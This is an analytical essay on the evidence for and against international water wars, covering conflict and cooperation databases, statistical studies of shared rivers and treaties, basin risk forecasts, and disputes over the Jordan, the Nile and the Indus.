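The successor to Basins at Risk is Oregon State's Transboundary Freshwater Diplomacy Database, which covers events, treaties and river organisations. *Tracking Conflict and Cooperation over the World's International Freshwater Resources* (Caplan, McCracken and colleagues, 2023) reports that conflicts have increased slightly since 2000, mostly over the quantity of water or over dams that one country builds without its neighbours' agreement. *Reflections on transboundary water conflict and cooperation trends* (Turgul, McCracken and colleagues,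 2024), by the same team, repeats the finding and adds that the most recent data, which are limited, show more low-level conflict and perhaps less cooperation. The team was still updating its events at the time. In 2025 its members still described cooperation as the approach that states prefer. *Harnessing the Benefits of Water Cooperation in an Increasingly Complex World* (Schmeier, McCracken and Wolf, 2025) counts one water war in all of history, in 2550 BCE, which Wolf's earlier article identifies as a fight between the Sumerian cities of Lagash and Umma.

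Basins at Risk also made a forecast of sorts. Yoffe and colleagues proposed that conflict becomes more likely when a basin changes faster than its institutions can adapt, for instance when a country builds a large dam without a treaty, or when an empire breaks up and leaves several new states along one river. The share of cooperative events fits the example of an empire breaking up. It was 64% between 1948 and 1970, when the British Empire was breaking up, rose to 82% in the calmer 1970s and early 1980s, and fell to about 60% in the years around the Soviet collapse.

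Yoffe and colleagues used such signs, along with poverty, crowding and bad relations, to pick out 29 basins that deserved a closer look. One was the Aral Sea basin, which contains the Isfara River, where Kyrgyz and Tajik forces fought in 2021. The list omits the Helmand, which Galgano singled out in 2024. The list also gives no deadlines or probabilities, and the researchers say they do not presume conflict will occur in any of the 29. They therefore deserve only a little credit for one hit in a huge basin that was already in dispute.

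### IWMI's part in the finding

Research that began at Oregon State is behind the finding that only a handful of the world's 300 or so shared basins have had conflict. Popular accounts often credit the finding to scientists at the International Water Management Institute (IWMI), saying they investigated the water-wars predictions. *Promoting cooperation through management of transboundary water resources* (IWMI, 2010), the usual citation, is a two-page leaflet that summarises the finding for a general audience. It is number eight in IWMI's Success Stories series.

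Mark Giordano links the two institutions. At Oregon State he worked on Basins at Risk and co-wrote the journal article that reported its main results, *International waters* (Wolf, Yoffe and Giordano, 2003). At IWMI he led the research theme on water and society and kept working with Wolf, mainly on treaties.

Smith's *Cooperation on small rivers can make a difference*, an article for IWMI that Tudor Rose published, gives the institute's own account of this work. It describes a review by Wolf and IWMI of more than 500 freshwater agreements, and credits the review with showing that cooperation outweighs conflict, especially where institutions are strong. A review of agreements could not have shown this alone, because it contains no conflicts to compare the agreements with. The comparison needs event data, which came from Oregon State. Giordano is more careful in the article, saying that countries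 have found "many, many ways to cooperate over water", though not necessarily the ways that theory recommends.

So IWMI did not check the predictions independently. Citing Oregon State and IWMI as two bodies that reached the same conclusion counts the same evidence twice. IWMI did review projections of water demand, which bear on the predictions in a different way.

The institute also tried to encourage cooperation directly. In the Ferghana Valley in Central Asia, it helped Kyrgyz, Tajik and Uzbek officials share data on two small rivers and settle disputes about them. Smith describes a Kyrgyz official using a radio phone from the project to warn his Tajik counterparts of heavy rain, which helped avert a flash flood. The institute hoped that cooperation on small rivers would spread. The fighting on the Isfara, another river in the same valley, broke out some years later. This suggests that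 good working relations between water officials do not spread very far by themselves, though one clash does not show that the project failed.

### Counting treaties

Giordano and Wolf's joint treaty research is more substantial than the leaflet. Giordano, Drieschova and colleagues (2014), in *A review of the evolution and state of transboundary freshwater treaties*, collected 688 agreements that states signed between 1820 and 2007. Many of these were amendments or additions to earlier ones. The researchers grouped each original agreement with its later amendments and additions, and counted 250 independent treaties, covering 113 basins and, at least nominally, almost 70% of the world's shared basin area. Comparing "688 treaties" with "37 violent incidents" therefore counts some treaties several times, though 250 is still a large number.

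Basins at Risk offers some evidence that treaties help. Among basins with many dams, those with treaties had an average grade of +4.2 and those without had +2.5. Countries that signed treaties had not been friendlier beforehand, and in the three years before signing they got on slightly worse than usual. However, the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of treaties. The team left out each basin's first treaty but counted any later one as a +6 event. Countries that sign one treaty often sign more, so some of the extra cooperation recorded in treaty basins is the signing of later treaties.

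Countries are signing fewer new water agreements than they used to. According to Turgul and colleagues, they signed 60 to 80 per decade between 1950 and 1980, more than 120 in the 1990s, slightly over 80 in the 2000s and slightly over 40 in the 2010s. The decline could be bad news, or it could mean that most of the countries willing to sign have done so. Agreements now cover 209 of 313 shared basins, and the gaps are mostly in the Middle East, South America and parts of Asia. Underground water is covered much less. Almost 600 aquifers cross borders, but only 15 agreements deal solely with them.

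### Cooperation under a stronger neighbour

Scholars of the London Water Research Group argue that what is called "cooperation" on a river can be a powerful state getting its way without fighting, through an agreement that a weaker neighbour has little choice but to accept. They call such a state a hydro-hegemon. Turgul and colleagues, whose database is one target of the criticism, accept much of it. They give Israel on the Jordan and India on the Ganges as examples of strong states that maintain unfair arrangements under the appearance of cooperation.

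The Oregon State method cannot account for this, because the team gave every treaty the same score, whatever its terms and however the parties came to sign it. Lesotho's 1986 agreement to send water to South Africa, for example, would score +6, even though South Africa had backed a coup in Lesotho only months earlier.

Wolf's 1998 figures suggest that such treaties are common. In 52 of the 145 treaties he examined, one side was clearly more powerful than the other. He found no division of the water in 77 and no means of enforcement in 116, although both counts include treaties for which he lacked the information. A treaty between unequal powers can still be fair, and one about flood warnings doesn't need to divide any water, but the number of treaties alone gives little idea of how well countries are sharing a river. GRID-Arendal, an environmental information centre in Norway, similarly calls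 the absence of conflict "at best, only a partial indicator" of how deep cooperation goes.

These points don't make the water-wars prediction right, because it was about war. If Bangladesh resents India's dam but is too weak to fight over it, the prediction is as wrong as if the two countries were friends. Domination may even be one reason so few states have fought over water.

A change in the balance of power may end a peace that rests on one side's weakness, though it should not end one that rests on fair treaties. Grievances can also build up under a treaty. Hussein, Poplawsky and Mohapatra point out in *The political context of change in transboundary freshwater agreements* that an agreement can itself cause conflict when people think it unjust. A forecaster who judges a basin safe by counting its treaties could therefore be badly wrong if the weaker state is catching up.

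### The Water Conflict Chronology

The Pacific Institute's Chronology lists only violent incidents. It goes back about 4,500 years and includes fighting within countries as well as between them. The institute sorts incidents by the role water played. Water is a trigger when people fight over access to it, such as when herders and farmers clash at a well. It is a weapon when an army floods a valley or cuts off a city's supply, and a casualty when someone attacks a dam or a pumping station. The institute counts an incident in every category that applies, so the three totals add up to more than the number of incidents.

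The Pacific Institute recorded 420 incidents in 2024. Its *Water Conflict Chronology fact sheet* (2025) gives the increase over 2023 as 18%, which implies about 356 incidents in 2023. Basins at Risk averaged less than one violent incident a year. Most of the gap between the two databases comes from what they include, rather than from a rise in violence over water since the 1990s.

In a statement from the Pacific Institute, Gleick said that violence over water had notably increased over twenty years, with a spike that began in 2022. He attributed part of the spike to attacks on dams and water systems in Ukraine, and the fact sheet also cites the fighting between Israel and the Palestinians. The destruction in both wars is real and can leave whole cities without safe water. But these wars began for reasons other than water, and they would have raised the numbers even if no country had been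 short of it.

The categories help to separate this effect from the rest. Incidents in all three have risen since the early 2000s, especially attacks on water systems, as one would expect if the big wars were driving the increase. Incidents in which water was used as a weapon fell very slightly in 2024. The trigger category is the one that bears on the argument about scarcity, and there the institute points to disputes over poor access to water in Africa, Latin America and South Asia, and to tension over drought in India and Iran.

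Some of the growth in triggers probably comes from better reporting. In 2000, a researcher in California was much less likely to hear about a fight at a village well than now, when a local news site may cover it within hours. The number of events per year in Oregon State's database tripled when its news archive changed, which suggests how strong this effect can be. Better reporting may explain part of the slow rise over the two decades before 2022, but it is a poor explanation for the sudden jump that year, because news coverage did not change that much in a year.

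A good test would count only trigger incidents reported by a fixed set of news sources, and perhaps only those in which someone died, since deaths are harder to overlook. It would then compare the trend in these incidents with the trend in violence generally. If fights over water grew no faster than other fights, the increase would mostly reflect a general rise in violence. Until somebody does this, the most likely interpretation is that people are fighting over water more often, mostly inside countries, but that the true increase is smaller than the rise in the recorded total.

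### Violence inside countries

Both camps agree that most violence over water is local. Wolf made this point in 1998, in the article that people cite for the claim that water brings cooperation. He mentioned deaths in a dispute between Indian states over the Cauvery river, and Californian farmers who blew up a pipeline that carried water to Los Angeles. In 1934 Arizona sent its militia and a ferry boat to stop a dam on the Colorado. His rule of thumb was that "geographic scale and intensity of conflict are inversely related", meaning that disputes over smaller areas tend to be more violent. He based this on examples, but the two databases broadly fit it.

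In Africa, much of the violence is between herders and farmers. The Pacific Institute names Burkina Faso, Mali, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Somalia and Kenya. It also names South Africa, where people have rioted and protested because the authorities failed to provide safe water. An article in New Security Beat about the book *Subnational Hydropolitics* describes skirmishes between Guatemalan villages and riots between ethnic groups in India. The article argues that scarcity alone seldom explains such violence, and that water disputes inside countries break out because people connect the water with their group identity. If so, equally severe shortages could cause riots in some districts but not others.

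Local instability over water can also spread across a border. Wolf notes that many of the Bangladeshis who lost their livelihoods after India built the Farakka Barrage moved to India. The dispute between the two governments added to instability in both countries but never came close to war.

### What each list leaves out

The two lists overlap very little, as a few incidents show. The entries for the Chronology apply its published categories.

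| Incident | Basins at Risk | Water Conflict Chronology |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Paraguay agree to build a dam, 1973 | Included, +4 | Left out, no violence |
| Bangladesh protests against India at the UN, 1976 | Included, −2 | Left out, no violence |
| Malian and Mauritanian villagers fight over a watering hole, 1999 | Included, −3 | Fits, as a trigger |
| Herders and farmers fight over water inside Nigeria | Left out, one country only | Fits, as a trigger |
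| An army attacks a Ukrainian dam | Left out, water only a target | Fits, as a casualty |
| Israel and Jordan talk secretly about their river | Missed, no public report | Left out, no violence |

Governments can therefore cooperate over most shared rivers while water-related violence rises, because that violence mainly involves villagers, rioters and armies already at war. This makes it a mistake to cite the 420 incidents as evidence that water wars are coming. It is also a mistake to cite the 67% cooperation figure as evidence that water is not a cause of bloodshed, since that figure covers only how states treat each other over water.

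The Chronology has no peaceful events, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a water dispute is to turn violent. It also counts a breached dam and a wrecked village pump equally, as one incident each. Basins at Risk includes peaceful events but covers only countries that share a basin, so it cannot show whether sharing a river makes two countries more likely to fight. That would require a comparison with pairs of countries that share no river.

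## Statistical studies of countries that share rivers

Toset, Gleditsch and Hegre (2000), in *Shared rivers and interstate conflict*, compared neighbouring countries that share a river with neighbours that do not. For every pair of countries with a common land border, they treated each year from 1880 to 1992 as a separate observation, which gave 11,476 usable cases. For each one, they recorded whether the two countries had begun a militarised dispute with at least one casualty.

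They then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the other factors fixed. Besides rivers, the factors included democracy, wealth, alliances, major-power status and how long the two countries had been at peace.

Toset and colleagues set their threshold at one casualty, much lower than war, because wars are too rare to analyse reliably and because they thought it unreasonable to expect disputes over water to escalate that far. Their study can therefore show whether shared rivers are associated with bloodshed between neighbours, but it does not test the water-wars prediction.

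### More disputes along rivers

With the other factors held fixed, neighbours that shared a river had 2.4 times the odds of a dispute (margin of error about 1.5 to 3.8). The absolute risk stayed small. In the model, a shared river raised the yearly chance of a dispute from about 0.5% to 1.2% for two moderately developed democracies that were unallied, long at peace and not major powers.

| Comparison | Period | Odds of a dispute |
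|---|---|---|
| Shared river against none, before controls | 1880–1992 | 3.7 times |
| Shared river against none, with controls | 1880–1992 | 2.4 times |
| Shared river against none, with controls | 1980–1992 | 2.4 times |
| River runs along the border, against none | 1980–1992 | 2.3 times |
| River crosses the border, against none | 1980–1992 | 3.5 times |
| At least one country short of water, against neither | 1980–1992 | About 4 times |

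The estimate for 1980–1992 is the same as for the whole period, so there was no sign that sharing a river was becoming more dangerous as populations grew. If the scarcity argument is right, conflict should be most likely where a river crosses the border, because one country is then upstream of the other. The estimates point that way, but the differences between types of river could easily be due to chance.

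Toset and colleagues had no data on what any of the disputes were about, so the result for water-short countries may not support the scarcity argument as it appears to. China and the Soviet Union fought in 1969 over where their border ran in the Ussuri river, and such a clash counts the same as one over irrigation.

Yoffe and colleagues could test this more directly because every event in their data concerns water. They found no significant link between a basin's water supply per person and how cooperative its countries were over water. Dry regions were about as cooperative as most others. In the eleven basins with suitable rainfall records, countries were marginally more cooperative in very dry years than in wet ones. The best single predictor was how friendly the countries were in general, and even that explained only about 12% of the variation. Dry neighbours do seem to clash more often,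 but perhaps mostly over things other than water. Many of them are in the Middle East, where disputes over land and nationality have given them many other reasons to fight.

### Rivers or borders

Neighbouring countries have many reasons to quarrel besides water, and a long, busy border gives them more reasons than a short one through a desert. A long, busy border is also more likely to have a river. The type of border is therefore a confounder, meaning that it is associated with both shared rivers and conflict and can make rivers appear to cause conflict even if they don't.

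Suppose that two neighbouring countries with a busy border have a 4% chance of a dispute each year, and two with a quiet border have a 1% chance, whether or not they share a river. If 90% of river-sharing pairs have busy borders but only 30% of other pairs do, the average risk will be 3.7% for river-sharing pairs and 1.9% for the others. Sharing a river would appear to nearly double the risk even though it had no effect.

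Toset and colleagues recognized that shared rivers might merely stand in for long borders, but they had not measured border length. They made the reasonable but indirect argument that, if this were so, the number of rivers two countries share should predict disputes better than whether they share any. It did not.

Two studies followed in 2006. In *Geographic Opportunity and Neomalthusian Willingness*, Furlong, Gleditsch and Hegre added new data on border length. Longer borders went with more conflict, but that link faded once the model included rivers and water scarcity. The effects of rivers and scarcity remained, and the researchers called them significant "although not dramatic". In *Conflicts over Shared Rivers*, Gleditsch, Furlong and colleagues examined whether the conflict came from scarcity or from "fuzzy boundaries", since a river that marks a border can change course and move the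 border. Countries in the same basin again had more disputes, but the evidence that scarcity was the reason was ambiguous.

Nils Petter Gleditsch had co-written all three studies, but he later revisited their findings. Brochmann and Gleditsch (2012), in *Shared Rivers and Conflict*, used a fuller dataset of rivers and a gravity model, which better controlled for neighbours' opportunities to fight. Bernauer and Böhmelt (2014), in *Basins at Risk – Predicting International River Basin Conflict and Cooperation*, summarise the model: conflict depends on the countries' populations and wealth, and falls with the distance between them. Brochmann and Gleditsch found that sharing a river added no detectable risk beyond that of being neighbours, and concluded that the earlier results were spurious.

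The new dataset also undermined the comparison between neighbours that share a river and neighbours that don't. About 80% of neighbouring pairs shared a river in the 2000 data, but nearly all of them did in the 2012 data. The older figures relied heavily on a United Nations register with large gaps. It listed one basin in the area of India and Bangladesh, where the two countries' joint commission counted 54 river systems. Some pairs in the original "no river" group probably did share a river, and the few that really had none are an unusual group to compare the rest with. In Science Norway's *Not more conflicts where rivers draw the line*, Marit Brochmann said it was practically impossible to separate the effect of a border river from that of the border.

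The 2012 study removed the evidence that shared rivers cause conflict, but it did not show that they are harmless. Brochmann and Gleditsch leave open the possibility that rivers are one reason why neighbours fight more than distant countries do. Among countries that share rivers, the study found a higher risk where one country lies upstream of the other, which is the arrangement that worries people who predict water wars. This finding gives them some support, but only for low-level conflict.

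### Whether treaties prevent disputes

In *Weathering climate change*, Tir and Stinnett (2012) asked whether the contents of a river treaty mattered. They studied pairs of countries that had signed one, covering 315 agreements from 1950 onwards. They gave each agreement one point for each of four features: joint monitoring of the river, a procedure for settling disputes, a means of enforcement, and an international organisation with authority over the agreement. Monitoring, for example, lets a downstream country tell whether a shortage comes from drought or from a neighbour taking too much water.

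Tir and Stinnett report that a treaty with one of these features cut the probability that two countries would begin a militarised dispute by 23%, and a treaty with all four cut it by 71%, compared with a treaty that had none. The number of treaties the countries had signed made no detectable difference, which is another reason not to judge a basin by counting its treaties.

The 71% is probably too high. In the model behind it, each feature multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 0.84, so four features should roughly halve them (0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.5). A second calculation in the same article gives a cut of 50% for countries with a typical water supply. Both figures involve some extrapolation. Only 7% of the treaties had any means of enforcement, so at most 7% had all four features.

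Tir and Stinnett also found that moving from abundant water to severe scarcity raised the probability of a dispute by 40%. Like Toset and colleagues, they counted disputes about any subject, on the theory that a quarrel over water can sour relations generally. They cite more targeted evidence from a 2006 study by Hensel, Mitchell and Sowers, which found that scarcity made militarised conflict over competing river claims more likely. This fits poorly with Yoffe and colleagues' data, which showed no link. Perhaps scarcity makes existing river disputes more dangerous without making countries less cooperative on average.

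The harder problem is that countries choose which treaties to sign. If friendly governments are readier to accept inspectors and arbitrators, strong treaties will be correlated with peace even if they don't cause it. Tir and Stinnett reply that earlier studies found no link between two countries' past conflicts and their readiness to sign river treaties or to include inspection and arbitration in them. Water scarcity, if anything, made both more likely. Tir and Stinnett also modelled treaty signing and disputes together, and the effect of strong treaties remained.

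These checks make it unlikely that the whole effect comes from friendly countries signing stronger treaties. They can't rule out that a government accepts a strong treaty because it has already decided to stop quarrelling, since its past conflicts would not reveal that decision. Boyes and Lynch-Dombroski (2025), in *River Conflicts and Hydrological Dominance*, note that why some countries reach strong agreements is still poorly understood, and argue that a country's dominance over the river can be crucial. One country's dominance over its neighbour could therefore explain both the treaty and the peace.

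### Lists of basins at risk

Researchers have also used such statistics to identify future risks. The best-known attempt is the Oregon State team's 2003 list of 29 basins at risk, which readers often take to cover the following five to ten years. The team was looking for risks well short of war. *Geography of international water conflict* (Yoffe, Fiske and colleagues, 2004) describes the aim as finding basins "at risk of political tensions".

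Four of the 29 basins on the list, those of the Aral Sea, the Jordan, the Nile and the Tigris-Euphrates, already had active disputes. Ten more showed warning signs and had seen protests over water, and fifteen showed only warning signs. No water war had broken out in any of them by 2013, and none has since. The list was bound to be partly right as a forecast of tension, because the first four basins were already tense when the team listed them. A proper check would compare how often new disputes broke out in the other 25 basins and in basins left off the list.

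Bernauer and Böhmelt did not run that check, but they tested whether a more formal version of the approach could predict conflict. The 2003 team had examined its indicators mostly one at a time and combined them by judgement. Bernauer and Böhmelt put sixteen factors and the time since the last conflict into one model, and used event data for 1997–2007 from the same set of news sources throughout. They counted a year as one of conflict for two countries in a basin if the median event between them was hostile. An event as mild as proposing a dam that the neighbour did not want could count as hostile.

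The researchers fitted the model to the years up to 2004 and then used it to predict 2005–2007. All thirteen conflictive cases in those three years fell in the top three fifths of predicted risk. Random guessing would have put about eight there, and would have put all thirteen there roughly once in 800 tries. So the model had some skill, but a warning that covers 60% of all cases is not much use to a diplomat. The researchers also already had the results for 2005–2007 when they made the prediction.

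Another of their measures shows how uncertain that skill is. It gives the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen conflictive case above a randomly chosen peaceful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.97 for 2005–2007, but only 0.66 when the researchers repeatedly held back a random quarter of the earlier data and predicted that instead. With only thirteen cases, luck could explain much of the difference.

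Bernauer and Böhmelt's list has 44 basins, only six of which were among the 29 on the 2003 list. It includes the St. John, which the United States shares with Canada. Four of the basins, including the Indus, are also on the list of basins where the model predicts cooperation. The newer list narrowly excludes the Aral Sea basin, where the 2021 fighting on the Isfara gave the 2003 list its only correct prediction.

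Russia later invaded Ukraine mainly for reasons other than water, but someone could easily claim the invasion as a successful prediction because the list includes the Dnieper and the Don, which the two countries share. Bernauer and Böhmelt expected no water war in any of their 44 basins, and so far they have been right.

In 2018, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a model that looks much further ahead. In *An innovative approach to the assessment of hydro-political risk*, Farinosi, Giupponi and colleagues trained a machine-learning program on past events and applied it to projections of climate and population. They project that the likelihood of "hydro-political interactions" will rise by an average of 74.9% by 2050 with moderate climate change, and by 95% by 2100 with extreme climate change. They expect particular pressure on the Nile, Ganges-Brahmaputra, Indus, Tigris-Euphrates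 and Colorado.

An interaction here can be friendly or hostile, so a new treaty counts as much as a threat. The percentages are relative increases, so a 95% rise would take a place with a 10% likelihood of an interaction to 19.5%. The researchers say that their "risk" is the risk of having a water issue to deal with, and that they did not study whether countries would respond by fighting or cooperating.

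George Dvorsky (2018) nevertheless wrote on the technology website Gizmodo that the research showed where "the inevitable water wars" were most likely to happen. The opening was partly a joke, as Dvorsky said in the next paragraph, but readers who stopped there would have got the study's subject backwards. PEER's announcement of the study, *The combination of climate change and demographic growth is likely to exacerbate*, referred only to "hydro-political issues" and tensions. The researchers are also partly to blame, because they used the word "risk" for a measure that rises when countries sign treaties.

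Nobody can score the 2018 projections until 2050. *Assessment of transboundary river basins for potential hydro-political tensions*, a 2017 risk map that Wolf co-wrote, covers "the next decade and beyond", a period with no end date.

### What 78 years without a water war rule out

The simplest forecast is based only on how often water wars have happened, without considering rivers, treaties or rainfall. By the definition used here, there were no water wars in the 78 years from 1949 to 2026. That does not mean the chance of one is zero, because a rare event can easily fail to happen for 78 years.

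Suppose the chance of a water war somewhere in the world is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of 78 years without one is then (1 − p)^78, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.8%. If p were higher than that, 78 years without a water war would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, so 3.8% is the 95% upper bound on p. After n years without an event, this bound is about 3/n, which here is 3/78.

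A yearly chance of 3.8% compounds to about 32% over ten years, so the record alone can't rule out a roughly one-in-three chance of a water war in the next decade.

That is the pessimistic end of the range. For a central estimate, statisticians often add half an event to the count, which avoids giving a probability of zero to something that has never happened. This gives 0.5/78, or about 0.6% a year and 6% per decade. If the risk were spread evenly over some 310 shared rivers, each would have about a one in 5,000 chance per decade, though the risk is surely concentrated in a few basins.

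The calculation assumes that each year is independent, that the yearly chance has not changed and will not change, and that the count of zero is right. Some people, including a crown prince of Jordan whom Toset and colleagues quote, have blamed the 1967 Arab-Israeli war largely on water. Toset and colleagues find such claims far-fetched, but counting it as a water war would raise the central estimate from 6% per decade to about 18%.

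The record does refute the boldest predictions, which called water wars inevitable within a few years. If the chance of a water war had been 90% in every decade, the chance of getting through all 78 years without one would have been about 1 in 60 million. Even at 50% per decade, it would have been under 1%.

The record counts very little against people who only called water wars possible. The central estimate is about a 38% chance of at least one water war between 2027 and 2100. Wolf's point that war is a poor way to get water is a reason to lower that estimate, and the recent rise in conflicts between states is a reason to raise it.

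## The river disputes that came closest to war

The count of zero water wars since 1949 depends on a few judgement calls, especially whether to include the Six-Day War of 1967. The other hard cases are disputes over the Nile, the Indus, the Isfara and the Helmand.

Sceptics usually accept one ancient case as a water war. Around 2500 BC the Sumerian cities of Lagash and Umma, in what is now southern Iraq, fought over their border and the channels along it. Wolf mentions this in a footnote to his statement that nobody has ever fought a war over water, citing only Jerrold Cooper's 1983 study of the surviving inscriptions. Cooper calls the episode a "border conflict" in his subtitle. Lagash's own rulers commissioned most of the inscriptions, in which they accuse Umma of trespassing on farmland as well as misusing canals. Nobody can reliably say how many people died, or whether the cities fought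 more over land or water, so the evidence doesn't justify calling it the only water war in history.

### The Jordan headwaters, 1964–67

In 1964 Israel began taking 320 million cubic metres a year from the Jordan basin through the National Water Carrier, a system of canals and pipes that supplied its coast and the Negev desert. Arab leaders had met that January to agree on a response. In *Hydropolitics along the Jordan River*, Wolf (1995) describes their three options: complaining to the United Nations, diverting the river's upper tributaries before they reached Israel, or going to war. A military assessment found the Arab states unprepared for war, and in September they chose to divert the tributaries.

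The plan was to divert two tributaries, the Hasbani in Lebanon and the Banias in Syria. The scheme was inefficient and involved pumping water up as much as 350 metres, but it could have taken 125 million cubic metres a year, cutting the Carrier's capacity by about a third and Israel's total water supply by about a ninth. Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, told American visitors that "if it came to it, we would have to fight for our waters".

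Israel used force, but limited it. The chapter *"Water Wars" and territorial adjustments* in Wolf's book describes attacks on the Syrian works in March, May and August 1965. The Israeli army fired on the works from long range with tanks and held back its artillery and aircraft, partly because the United States had warned Israel that it would oppose pre-emptive action. Lebanon stopped work on its part of the scheme in July 1965. On 14 July 1966 Israel sent aircraft, and Syria stopped building.

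The known death toll is small, though incomplete. The UN Security Council's *Joint Draft Resolution* (1964), submitted by Britain and the United States, regretted "the loss of life on both sides" in a clash that November but gave no figures. Syria told the United Nations that the 1966 raid had killed one woman and wounded nine civilians, and that Israeli aircraft had destroyed bulldozers with napalm. Israel's ambassador justified the raid by blaming Syria for four landmine explosions that had killed two Israelis in the previous 24 hours, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.N. To Discuss Israeli Air Raid*. The raid was therefore not purely about water, even though its target was a waterworks that Israel had publicly sworn to stop.

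These attacks are the clearest modern case of a state using its army to protect its water supply. They were far too small to be a war, unless they are counted as the first stage of the war that followed.

### Whether water caused the Six-Day War

Israel attacked Egypt's airfields on 5 June 1967, less than eleven months after the raid. The best-known claim that water caused the war comes from Ariel Sharon, later Israel's prime minister, who wrote that the war really began when Israel decided to act against the diversion, which he called "a stark issue of life and death". A Guardian article carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn attributes this to his autobiography, while RFE/RL attributes part of it to a 2003 BBC interview. Sharon was a general in 1967, but his division fought in the Sinai desert, far from the Jordan.

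Wolf quotes a more careful version of the argument from the political scientist Nadav Safran, who thought the attacks on the diversion works set off "a prolonged chain reaction of border violence" that led to the war. The war's results also encourage the suspicion that water was a motive. Israel ended the war holding almost all the Jordan's headwaters, along with the West Bank, which lies over three aquifers that were providing about 30% of Israel's water by the 1990s.

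The order of events counts against both versions. In his 1998 article, Wolf argues that the July 1966 raid effectively ended the water dispute between Israel and Syria. Violence on their border continued for other reasons, and an air battle in April 1967 began after Syria fired at an Israeli tractor ploughing in a demilitarised zone. The war began on the Egyptian front, after Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, demanded in May that United Nations troops leave Sinai and announced a blockade of Israel's southern port.

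Israel's conduct of the war also makes little sense if its aim was to seize water. In another chapter of the 1995 book, *Hydroconspiracy theories*, Wolf notes that Israel had agreed not to fight Jordan unless Jordan attacked first, and moved into the West Bank only after Jordanian shelling. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, resisted invading the Golan Heights, where the Banias rises, because he feared drawing in the Soviet Union. He relented on 9 June, after people from Israel's northern settlements asked him to protect them from Syrian guns. Israeli troops then stopped just outside Ghajar, a village overlooking the springs that feed the Hasbani in summer, reportedly because their maps wrongly placed the village in Lebanon.

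Some of Wolf's other evidence is weaker. He found only one mention of water in a large collection of documents and speeches from 1967, but a government that meant to seize a river would probably not have announced it. He also interviewed Avraham Tamir, a general who had helped to define Israel's strategic needs in 1967. "For the price of one week's fighting, you could build five desalination plants," Tamir told him in 1991. But desalination was a much less realistic alternative in 1967, and an American plan from that year for three nuclear desalination plants later ran into trouble, partly over its cost.

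The water dispute had made Israel and Syria more hostile to each other, so it was probably one cause of the Six-Day War, though not a main one. The crisis that started the fighting was between Israel and Egypt, over Sinai and access to the sea, and it could easily have happened even if nobody had tried to divert the Banias. The war was therefore not a water war by the definition used here. It would count under a definition that included any war to which water contributed, but by that standard it would also be a war over many other things.

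Water may have mattered more afterwards, when Israel decided whether to keep the land. Wolf quotes a 1985 article in which Frey and Naff called water "perhaps the main factor" in Israel's decision to keep the territory. But Dayan considered the Golan negotiable just after the war. Even if Frey and Naff were right, water need not have been the reason for the invasion.

### The Nile from threats to a finished dam

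Most of the Nile water that Egypt depends on starts as rain in Ethiopia. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, quarrelled with Ethiopia over his plan to send some of that water to Israel, and warned that if Ethiopia blocked the river there would be "no alternative for us but to use force".

Egypt's threats seem to have worked for a long time. Zeitoun, Eid-Sabbagh and colleagues (2013) argue in *Hydro-Hegemony in the Upper Jordan Waterscape* that Ethiopia long failed to build any dam that would hold back the Nile because it knew how Egypt would respond. They call this reputational power, meaning that the weaker state gives way because it expects a reaction, so the stronger one need not act. On this account, Egypt's willingness to fight was part of the reason for peace on the Nile, and Sadat's threat helped prevent a war.

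By 2013 Zeitoun and colleagues thought that Egypt's relative power and its ability to deter dams were both fading. Ethiopia had begun building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in April 2011, weeks after a revolution brought down Egypt's president. In 2013 Egyptian politicians discussed sabotaging the dam at a meeting, unaware that they were on live television. Ethiopia began filling the reservoir in 2020 and inaugurated the dam in September 2025.

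Egypt therefore had nine years to bomb an unfinished dam with little or no water behind it. That would have been a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It was never easy, because the site is more than 1,000 kilometres from Egypt, on the far side of Sudan. It is much harder to justify now, because breaching the dam with its reservoir full would send a catastrophic flood into Sudan, Egypt's partner in the dispute. The best time for Egypt to fight over the dam has probably passed.

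The dam is also less of a threat than the word "blocked" suggests, because to generate electricity it has to let water through its turbines and on downstream. Egypt lost some flow while the reservoir was filling. It still worries that Ethiopia might hold water back in a long drought, so it wants a binding agreement on how much Ethiopia would release.

There was still no agreement in late 2026. Africa Intelligence's *Trump envoy offers new mediation on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam* (2026) counts fifteen years of talks in which Washington, the United Nations and the African Union all failed to bring the sides together. What Egypt's leaders said that autumn depended on who was speaking:

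- On 4 October the prime minister committed Egypt to a diplomatic solution, while calling the river a matter of "existential importance", in The National's *Egypt committed to diplomatic solution on Nile dam dispute with Ethiopia* (2026).
- Less than three weeks later the water minister said Egypt had exhausted every path of negotiation, according to Egypt Independent's *Egypt reveals what happened behind closed doors with GERD negotiations* (2026).
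- On 25 October President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi said Egypt would accept no fait accompli that compromised its water security, a warning reported in allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers* (2026).
- On 2 November Egypt and Sudan jointly called their water security "indivisible" and again demanded a binding agreement, as described in allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026).

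Egypt was still interested in mediation, although the water minister's remark alone might have led readers to expect war. In allAfrica's *Egypt Reveals Somalia's Failed Mediation Effort in Dispute With Ethiopia* (2026), the Egyptian foreign minister describes Somalia's attempt to broker a settlement, which Ethiopia turned down. Egyptian media reported that Somalia had offered landlocked Ethiopia use of a port on the Indian Ocean.

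The offer of a port shows how closely the dispute is now linked to others. Ethiopia wants access to the sea, and Egypt has sent weapons to Somalia. If the two countries fight, it may well be in or around Somalia or the Red Sea, and historians would then argue about how much the Nile had to do with it, as they have argued about the Jordan. So far the dispute is not a water war, because nobody has died in fighting between the two countries over the dam.

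### The Indus

The dispute over the Indus dates from the partition of British India. In April 1948 the Indian province of East Punjab closed canals that watered fields in Pakistan, and reopened them about a month later after an agreement. India and Pakistan were already fighting over Kashmir, which several rivers of the Indus system cross. Water gave both governments another reason to want Kashmir, but they were fighting mainly over which country it should join.

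India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960, after nine years of negotiation. It gave India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones, which carry roughly 80% of the basin's water. India kept limited rights to use the western rivers for irrigation, electricity and storage. The treaty survived full-scale wars in 1965 and 1971 and a smaller one in 1999.

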